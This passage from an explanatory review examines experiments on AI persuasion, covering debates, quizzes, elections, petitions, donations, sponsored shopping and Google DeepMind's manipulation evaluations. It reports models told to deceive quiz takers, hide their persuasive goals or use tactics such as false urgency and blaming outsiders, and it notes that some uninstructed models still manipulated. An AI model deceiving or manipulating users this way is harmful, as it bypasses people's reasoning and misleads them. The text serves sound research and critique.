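The results support the fear that persuasion will become cheap. With the reward model, the small Llama model had an effect of 8.97 points, compared with 8.55 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in the same experiment. The small model can run on a laptop, and anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. In the University of Oxford's announcement, Hackenburg said that people could fine-tune very small, widely available models to match huge proprietary ones.

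The system was more complex than that description suggests. Fine-tuning the small model did little, and most of the gain came from a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. It scored 12 candidates for every reply. Someone copying the method would need similar data and a capable model to do the scoring, although an open model might now be good enough. The conversations may be harder to replace. For the 2026 experiments, the UK AI Security Institute did not allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because those labelled with changes in opinion could help others train persuasive models.

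The evidence instruction is a paragraph of ordinary English that anyone can give to a chatbot, and it added about as many points as the reward model did.

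## AI compared with human persuaders and campaigns

The UK experiments mostly compared persuasive conversations with chats about subjects such as pets. That comparison shows that models can change opinions, but not that they add to the danger, because people and campaigns change opinions too. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect on society should be judged against what people would otherwise have been doing. Nobody knows exactly what that is, so researchers choose a stand-in, and their choice determines what the experiment can show.

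| What the comparison group gets | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| An unrelated video or chat (a placebo) | Whether the model changes opinions at all |
| A written message | Whether conversation adds anything to text |
| A conversation with a person | Whether the model persuades better than someone doing the same job |
| A campaign video | Whether the model beats what campaigns already use, among people who see it |

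The same AI can seem more or less persuasive depending on what it is compared with. Even studies that compare AI with human persuaders reach different results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to the context of each study.

### Debates, quizzes and elections

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated American political and social issues online for about ten minutes. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received personal details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the study measured movement towards the opponent's side.

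Compared with a human opponent who had no personal data, GPT-4 with the data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 percent (95 percent confidence interval 26 to 161). Without the data, the increase was 22 percent (−16 to 77). News reports often quote the first result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time, which is the odds ratio converted to a probability (1.812/2.812 = 0.644). This figure excludes cases where the two opponents were equally persuasive, and it does not mean that GPT-4 changed 64 percent of minds.

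The original article also stated that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that statement in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, not 0.04, so the experiment doesn't establish that personal data helped. The larger UK experiments suggest that it helps only slightly.

The human opponents were also a weak benchmark. They received no payment for persuading anyone, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to finish more convinced of the side they had been told to argue. The study had no placebo group, so the researchers could not separate the opponent's influence from the effect of arguing a side.

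In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money by steering them to a particular answer. The experiment randomized whether that answer was correct for each question.

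| Share of questions answered correctly | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone answered 70.2 percent of questions correctly. A deceptive Claude lowered accuracy by 15 points from that level, 7 points more than a paid human deceiver did. About half of the drop would therefore have occurred with the human too.

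Quiz takers followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a person's on the first question, but the gap narrowed by about one point with each further question. Those who had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude tended to trust it less afterwards. In a follow-up experiment, quiz takers did not follow DeepSeek v3's advice significantly more often overall than others had followed the human persuaders' advice in the first experiment, although DeepSeek was better at misleading people.

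Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the candidate the model favoured rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris model (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The shifts reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where opinions were presumably less settled. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

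Vargiu and Nai compare Lin and colleagues' results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But the chatbot results measure support for a candidate on a scale, not vote choice, and a Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris still votes for Trump. As Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the advertising figures also come from other experiments with other participants, which weakens the comparison. Lin and colleagues showed that a chatbot can shift preferences between well-known candidates, but showing that it persuades better than advertising would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to one or the other.

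### Chatbots against campaign videos

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with more than 10,000 people. In the first, participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about university fees for illegal immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining his support for lower fees, or watched an unrelated video. Claude moved opinions by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher's video moved them by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The second experiment covered three issues, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

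The 2026 study by Chen, Kalla and Le reached a different result with newer models. In August 2025, 12,988 people took part in an experiment on immigrants' university fees and the minimum wage. On immigration, the models had an average effect of 20.3 percentage points and the human condition 13.5, compared with a placebo video. The paper reports these as 0.203 and 0.135 "scale points", but they are differences in the share of people who supported the policy.

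The human condition was a 43-second video of an advocate, while the chatbot conversations could last more than eight minutes, so the chatbots had far more time to make their case. The result shows that a chatbot beat one campaign video. That comparison is useful to a campaign deciding what to show people, but it doesn't show that the chatbot would beat a live canvasser.

The evidence on the minimum wage is even weaker. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, and the researchers moved the people who saw the blank page into the placebo group. They instead used an estimate from the 2025 study and reweighted it to match the new participants, which lowered it from 9.7 to 5.9 points, compared with the models' average of 13.6. The second experiment, with 6,157 people in November 2025, had no human condition. The conclusion that models outperform campaign advertisements thus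 depends on one randomized comparison with one video.

The two experiments are more informative about differences between models. Some participants chatted with a model told only to persuade (the plain prompt), and others with a model given the facts-and-evidence instruction from the UK experiments (the information prompt).

| Effect on share supporting the model's side (points) | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
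|---|---|---|
| **August 2025** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| **November 2025** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

When the results are averaged over both prompts, Claude came first in each experiment and Grok generally last, with the Google and OpenAI models between them. But the most persuasive combination in the table is GPT-5 with the plain prompt, so Claude's first place in November depends on weighting the two prompts equally, whereas someone trying to persuade voters would use whichever prompt worked best.

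The information prompt had been the best of eight strategies in the UK, but here it gave no overall advantage. The small August gains for Claude and Grok could easily be chance. The 4.4-point fall for GPT-4.1 is harder to attribute to chance, since its standard error is about 1.6, and GPT-5 fell even more. Chen and colleagues also used a model to rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Suggesting concrete actions, which GPT-5 did often under the plain prompt, was associated with larger shifts in opinion, but citing sources and numbers was not. Chen and colleagues did not randomize these strategies, and a chatbot may well suggest signing a petition because the person already seems convinced.

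Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the improvement since their earlier study to more capable models, but the instructions had also changed. In the 2025 study, the chatbots were told to listen, build rapport and use simple language, and they typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. In August 2025, the median was 614 words. Running the older models with the new prompts would show how much of the improvement came from the models.

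### Live opponents with something to win

The 2026 UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with much stronger human persuaders. Participants chatted by text with either a model or a live person, while a control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

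| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over ordinary workers was twice its lead over coached debaters, although the AI conversations were about equally persuasive throughout. The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Coaching increased their persuasive effect by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI average.

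Written conversation favoured the AI, which produced 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. When restricted to the short, delayed replies described earlier, the AI only tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6). The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but presumably most of those were spoken, so the experiments do not show who would be more persuasive in person. By the follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable and AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

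### Who would talk to the bot?

All these experiments measure persuasion among people who have agreed to take part. The effect on a whole population is roughly

share of people who have the conversation × average effect on those people

If a conversation moves opinion by 5 points but only 1 percent of voters have one, the average shift is 0.05 points.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured the cost of starting such conversations by buying Meta advertisements that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They got 55 conversations for $199.74, which comes to $3.68 each after adding 5 cents for running the model. A second campaign offered people $1 to chat and lowered the cost to $2.64 per conversation. Recruiting through Prolific cost $2.39. They then divided each cost by roughly 5 percentage points, the effect that remained about a month after a conversation in their experiment.

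| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper only because of the third column. The human video in the experiment also had a lasting effect of about 5 points, but Chen and colleagues assumed that a real advertisement would keep just 1 percent of it, because people outside a study needn't pay attention. They assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1 percent was the lowest answer from 12 experts they surveyed, and the median was 14 percent. At 14 percent, the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter. Advertisements are the cheapest option if they keep more than about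 2 percent of their effect, even if the chatbots keep all of theirs. If the chatbots also keep only 14 percent, they cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because people have to look at the screen to reply to a chatbot. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Prolific engaged more readily than those recruited through Meta, so the survey effect is probably too high for the Meta rows. The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the result, because the 5 points refer to support for one policy on university fees, not votes.

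Reach was also limited, since only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1 (0.9 percent) wrote to the chatbot at least twice. Multiplying that share by the 5-point shift gives an average of 0.044 points, or one persuaded person for every 2,300 who saw the offer. Doubling the model's persuasiveness would double that average, while getting a tenth of people to talk would multiply it by 11. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones.

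The need to find an audience limits outside campaigns, but it does little to protect voters from the owner of a chatbot that people already use, or from someone who gains control of one. A slight bias in that chatbot's answers could have a larger total effect than a much more persuasive chatbot that few people use.

Campaigns also already hold text conversations with voters, often through volunteers. The campaign pays to reach those voters whether a person or an AI writes the messages, so the relevant comparison is with live humans. Even if the AI were only as persuasive as a person, the difference in cost would matter. A 14-minute conversation, the median in the UK experiments on attitudes, costs £2.80 in wages at the £12 an hour that the ordinary workers earned, compared with about 5 cents for the chatbot that Chen and colleagues ran.

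## Whether AI changes what people do: petitions, donations and manipulated choices

Most persuasion experiments record what people say they think, which may differ from what they do. David Rand, a senior author of the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, estimated in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about one in 25 Americans, and about one in ten people in Canada and Poland, changed how they intended to vote after talking to a chatbot. He added that voting intentions are not votes. Ballots are secret, so researchers have turned to actions they can observe, such as signing a petition, giving money or choosing a product.

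### Signing real petitions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues report two pre-registered experiments, from September 2025 and March 2026, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Each experiment used eight real petitions on subjects such as voting reform, facial recognition, farmed pigs and child poverty, and six of the petitions appeared in both experiments.

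Most participants talked with a model about one randomly assigned petition. The researchers told the model to persuade the participant to sign without revealing this aim. About a fifth of participants formed the control arm and talked with a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling or antibiotics. Conversations averaged about five exchanges and seven minutes.

Everyone then had the chance to sign. People who said they wanted to could open a separate web page, where they had to enter their first and last names and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. People could still enter a made-up name, but this is a much stricter test than asking them whether they would sign.

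In the first experiment, the conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. People in the treatment arm also gave the organisation an extra 4.9 percent of a bonus they had earned, or about 8 pence. They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money raised in the study with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity. They clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that earned money for the cause, but this effect was not statistically significant when the researchers excluded the child poverty petition.

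In the second experiment, the increase in signing was 19.7 points. New instructions aimed at getting people to act may explain part of the improvement, but they cannot explain all of it, because the instruction to give facts about the issue, which was used in both experiments, also did better the second time (about 16 points, compared with 12). The models, the participants and some of the petitions had also changed.

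The second experiment compared eight strategies:

| Strategy given to the model | Increase in signing (points) |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Ask for a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Give facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies had effects between those in the last two rows. They were emotional appeals, telling people they are the kind of person who acts on their values, asking them to imagine regretting inaction, and showing what one person's action achieves. Every strategy worked, and the best added only 7.5 points more than the worst.

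### Do changes in opinion predict changes in behaviour?

The researchers also measured support for each petition, and found no evidence that the conditions that changed opinions most produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instruction) and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the effects as uncorrelated and warn that studies of attitudes may give a misleading picture of AI's influence on behaviour.

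Although thousands of people took part, these correlations rest on 15 and eight data points. The usual way to put an interval around a correlation r is to convert it with Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of points. For the first experiment, z is 0.05 and its standard error is 1/√12, or 0.29. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to correlations gives a 95 percent interval from −0.47 to 0.55. For the second experiment, the interval runs from −0.60 to 0.79. Both results are therefore compatible with a fairly strong positive relationship, no relationship, or a negative one. The first experiment would have had 80 percent power if the true correlation were about 0.67, and the second if it were about 0.85.

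Sampling error also pulls the observed correlations towards zero. Each condition in the first experiment had only about 430 people, so its signing rate had a margin of error of up to 5 percentage points. In the second experiment, a standard test for differences between the strategies gave a statistic of 22.4, whereas the average would be 7 if all the strategies were equally effective. This suggests roughly a third of the variation between strategies was chance.

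The results for the factual strategy are better evidence that opinion and behaviour respond to different things. Giving facts about the issue did best in the earlier UK experiments on attitudes. Here it was again among the best strategies for raising support for the petition, but it came last for signatures, adding about 4 points fewer than the average of the other seven strategies, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points. The researchers pre-registered this comparison, which uses thousands of randomly assigned people instead of eight averages. But in the first experiment, the factual instructions did about as well as the others on signing (12 points compared with 13). The advantage of facts therefore disappears when the outcome is an action, but it is less certain that facts are worse than other strategies.

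Participants' ratings of how much they had learned show the same pattern. In the first experiment, opinions changed more in conditions where people felt they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87), but signatures were no more common (−0.15). Although there are only 15 data points, the intervals for the two correlations do not overlap.

If the correlation between conditions were near zero, ranking models or prompts by their effect on opinion would not predict their ranking on behaviour. This would not mean that changing someone's mind has no effect on what they do. On average, the conversations increased both support and signing.

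### Mobilizing people who already agree

Signing increased mostly among people who already supported the petition, while opinions changed mostly among those who did not. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to political scientists' distinction between mobilizing supporters and persuading opponents. A supporter may need only a reminder and a convenient link, whereas someone whose opinion has improved only slightly may still not want to sign. The researchers' check suggested that the pattern did not arise because supporters have less room to move up an opinion scale. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

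If the pattern holds, an experiment that measures only attitudes could miss much of what a campaign gains from AI. A chatbot that gets many existing supporters to sign, donate or turn up without changing their views would show no effect on a 0-to-100 attitude scale. The same pattern limits what a campaign can do for a cause that few people support.

The control group in the petition experiments received no appeal, so the experiments do not show that an AI is better than a leaflet or a volunteer at getting signatures. Signing also had little consequence for participants beyond some future emails.

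### Giving money and choosing products

In the final experiment of Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert persuaders, participants chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with a model discussing a neutral topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years, and they earned £140 an hour in the experiment.

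Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 percent of the bonus (95 percent confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0), compared with 6.6 percent (1.5 to 11.6) for the canvassers. The researchers describe Claude as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from very small to more than half of Claude's. The difference of 14.7 percentage points (11.3 to 18.1) is more reliable.

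Claude's effect on donations was also about four times the 4.9 percent in the first petition experiment. The most likely reason is that Claude asked for money, while the models in the petition experiment asked for a signature and the donation came as an afterthought. Estimates of AI's effect on behaviour therefore depend on whether the conversation was about the behaviour the researchers measured.

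In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversation, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and asked them again. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donation. Fading matters less for actions than for opinions, though. A change of opinion that disappears before an election may have no consequences, but money already donated and signatures already collected still count after the effect fades.

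*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment in which researchers randomly labelled one in five products as sponsored and varied how people shopped. With an ordinary search page, 22.4 percent of participants picked a sponsored product, about what chance would produce. The share was about 27 percent with a chatbot that displayed sponsored products without promoting them, and 61.2 percent with a chatbot that tried to sell them. Most of the effect therefore came from the sales effort, not the chat format.

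Warning people that the chatbot would promote some products, and marking which ones, lowered the share only to 55.5 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. Disclosure may help a little, but it clearly did not return people's choices to what they were with a search page.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Signing a petition to protect trees is not obviously harmful, but other experiments have studied manipulation directly. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied 233 people making financial and emotional decisions. In a far larger Google DeepMind project, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people, covering three topics in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

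| Subject | Decision | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy | Sign a petition anonymously | Give part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Divide pretend savings between a safer and a riskier fund | Ask to talk to a financial adviser | Invest an extra bonus in the chosen strategy |
| Health | Choose between two food supplements | Ask to talk to a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

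The researchers invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards. Signing was therefore a weaker test than in the UK petition experiments, where people gave their names to a real organisation.

Participants first recorded their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, or the split of their savings. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the instructed condition, the researchers told the model to argue for one option using specific manipulative tactics. In the uninstructed condition, they gave the model the same kind of hidden goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive people or invent information. Participants in the control condition turned over cards with short written arguments instead of talking to the model.

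The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison estimates how much a model adds to one-sided reading material. Comparing the model with a chat about pets would have shown the total effect of the model's arguments. Using the cards makes the effects look smaller than those in most persuasion experiments, but it is arguably fairer because people meet one-sided material everywhere.

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if a person who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option moved at least halfway to full support. They counted it as flipped if a person who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. The table gives the odds of each outcome compared with the cards, where 1 means no difference.

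| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Belief strengthened | Belief flipped | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Told to manipulate** | | | | |
| Public policy | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
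| **Given only a hidden goal** | | | | |
| Public policy | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The effects on behaviour were smaller than the effects on belief in nearly every case. In finance, the instructed model changed the minds of 65 percent of the people who had leaned the other way, compared with 35 percent for the cards. It persuaded 62 percent of people to invest their bonus, compared with 52 percent for the cards. In public policy, 40 percent signed the petition after talking to the instructed model and 34 percent after reading the cards. In health, no effect on behaviour was distinguishable from zero. The uninstructed model was also worse than the cards at strengthening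 health beliefs.

### Differences between subjects and countries

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), highlighted that the AI was least effective on health. But the instructed model flipped 55 percent of its opponents on health, more than the 49 percent it flipped on public policy. The raw percentages suggest that it looked weak on health largely because it was compared with health cards that flipped 46 percent by themselves, while the policy cards flipped 31 percent.

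Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which people may have found more convincing than the summaries of search results or analysts' opinions on the other cards. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The low odds ratios are therefore weak evidence that people are hard to manipulate about their health.

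Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not apply elsewhere. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and America differed from each other in only five of 12. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit money when the topic was health or public policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

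However, these tests pooled all three conditions, including the people who only read cards, so a difference in outcomes between countries doesn't show that the model had more influence in one of them. If Indians were more willing to donate regardless of what they had read or heard, the tests would give the same result. Showing a difference in susceptibility would require comparing the gap between the model and card conditions across countries.

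Estimates of those gaps would be rather imprecise. With about 1,100 people per country and subject, each condition had fewer than 400. For an outcome that happens about 40 percent of the time, the model's effect within one country would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The difference between two countries' effects would have a margin of about 10 points, so only large national differences would be detectable.

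### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. A model could be high in either one and low in the other.

The study measured propensity by having another language model search the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, blaming an outside group and making people doubt their own perception. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of the instructed model's replies and 8.8 percent of the replies from the uninstructed model, which had a hidden goal but had not been asked to use the tactics.

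The counts are rough because the automated judge was unreliable on harder cases. It agreed with experts on 95 percent of clear examples, but its accuracy fell to 57 percent on a harder set labeled by ordinary people. The experts did not agree much with those labels either. False alarms probably do not account for all of the 8.8 percent, since the judge found tactics in only 1.9 percent of replies in simulated conversations where the model was only asked to help someone decide. But the simulations exaggerated the problem. In both the instructed and uninstructed conditions, the share of replies with tactics was more than twice as high when a language model played the participant as it was with real people.

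On public policy, the model instructed to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the uninstructed one, but won over only slightly more opponents (about 49 percent, compared with 46 percent). Akbulut and colleagues infer that the frequency of manipulation does not reliably predict its effect. But a 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +10 percentage points, so the extra manipulation could have been useless or fairly effective.

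The results in finance and health fit the conclusion less well. Instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of strengthened beliefs in finance from 42 to 49 percent and the share of flipped preferences in health from 41 to 55 percent, both statistically significant increases. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in public policy, so these increases could have come from more manipulation or from other effects of the longer instructions. The model without those instructions was told not to deceive, which could also have restrained it in other ways.

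Within the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while blaming outsiders and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. None of the tactics was significantly associated with behaviour. Since the tactics were not randomized, the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. An experiment that assigned one tactic at a time would show which ones work.

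It is still useful to measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it influences people. A developer can count the tactics before release without exposing anyone to them, and can train the model to use fewer. But if most of the model's influence comes from ordinary argument, removing the tactics may make it more honest without making it much less influential.

### When a change counts as harm

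The strongest result involving money in the Google DeepMind studies shows why it is hard to call a measured change harmful. A US participant who invested the extra $1 bonus would receive $2 if the chosen strategy grew by more than 5 percent, $1 if it stayed roughly level and 50 cents if it fell by more than 5 percent. Investing was a good bet unless a fall was more than twice as likely as a rise, so the model may well have talked people into a sensible decision. The measure also counted anyone who invested, whichever strategy they chose, so it could include some who had rejected the model's advice.

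Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by how it influences people, rather than by outcomes alone. In their definition, it gets around people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this view, manipulation always does some harm, even if the person ends up better off. Rational persuasion offers evidence that people can weigh and is open about its goal. Simon (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describing persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject.

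Evaluators can apply the process definition to a transcript, and it fits the view that frightening people into a good decision wrongs them. But if the definition requires openness about the goal, many of the persuasion experiments would count as manipulation, including those in which the model gave accurate facts, because the researchers told the models to hide their purpose. It is also unclear whether people can really inspect reasons that a model produces so quickly.

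Manipulation can also be defined by its outcomes. King describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, and the European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues explain, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Such definitions exclude harmless trickery and focus on what most people fear. But researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, and in politics people disagree about which outcomes are harmful. Someone who opposes a policy, for example, will tend to see a shift towards it as harmful.

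Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose a standard that does not require agreement about the right answer. They compare the effect of talking to an AI with that of a deliberative poll. The organisers of such a poll survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the subject in small groups, question experts with opposing views, and answer the survey again. If people generally accept this as a fair way to change one's mind, an AI that moves opinion in the same direction is less concerning.

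The researchers took 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, climate, voting and chatbot design from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss one group of proposals with one of six models, or to chat about travel. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Across the proposals, average changes of opinion after the AI conversations were positively associated with those in the polls, for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The travel conversations showed no such association. The six models had similar effects.

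The match was only partial, because deliberation had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, while the AI conversations left the gap about the same. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

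The researchers call the benchmark procedural, but it compares people's final opinions. An AI that frightened users into the same opinions that citizens reach through careful discussion would score well. The researchers accept that very different processes can produce similar shifts. They also warn against training models to match the polls, because a model might have better information than the briefing materials did, in which case diverging from the polls would be right.

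The polls are open to dispute. Somebody has to choose the experts and the briefing materials, the ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, and old results become unreliable as facts change. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration for that last reason, so the benchmark can omit the issues where manipulation would matter most. Averaging agreement over 65 proposals could also hide a deliberate bias on one of them. The researchers recommend examining large differences case by case, especially any that would benefit the company that made the model.

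Deliberative polls also measure opinions, so they offer no standard for judging a purchase or a signature from someone who already agreed. The shopping experiment included a more direct check for such choices. Participants could keep the product they had chosen or take cash, and they could revise that decision after the researchers revealed which products were sponsored. A choice that people reverse once they learn how someone influenced it is a good candidate for manipulation. But the check can miss manipulation, because people may stand by a choice to avoid admitting that a chatbot fooled them.

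## How the designs compare: controls, participants, power, cost and who runs them

The table compares the main experiments. Intervals marked "about" are rough ones calculated from the researchers' published figures where they gave no interval.

| Trial | Participants | Control | Safeguards or instructions | Outcome | Main estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, attack plans | 36 researchers in 12 teams | Internet only | Safeguards on | Expert score, 1 to 9 | −0.22 points (about −1.2 to +0.8) |
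| OpenAI, planning tasks | 50 biology PhDs, 50 students | Internet only | Off for PhDs, on for students | Accuracy, 1 to 10 | +0.88 for PhDs, +0.25 for students; neither significant after correction |
| Anthropic, attack plans with Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors | Internet only | Off | Share of marks | 2.53 times the control score (about 1.7 to 3.7) |
| Gupta and colleagues, attack plans | 527 people with little training | Search engine | Unreleased model, before extra safeguards | Expert ratings | Material uplift in one domain of four |
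| Zhang and colleagues, biology questions | 57 novices | Internet only | On | Correct answers | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Active Site, laboratory work | 153 novices | Internet only | Filters off | Three tasks completed | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Aguirre and colleagues, cyberattack exercises | 157 novices and technical people | No AI | On | Attack chain completed | +18 percentage points for novices on the easiest chain, not significant |
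| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions | 42,357 UK adults | Unrelated chat, or other instructions | Told to persuade | Opinion, 0 to 100 | +2.29 points from telling the model to use facts (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Salvi and colleagues, debates | 900 people | Human opponent | Told to argue a side | Agreement, 1 to 5 | Odds ratio 1.81 with personal data (1.26 to 2.61) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 UK adults | Unrelated chat | Told to persuade | Real signatures | +12.8 and +19.7 percentage points |
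| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Online volunteers | Professional canvassers | Told to persuade | Share of a £1 bonus | +14.7 percentage points (11.3 to 18.1) |
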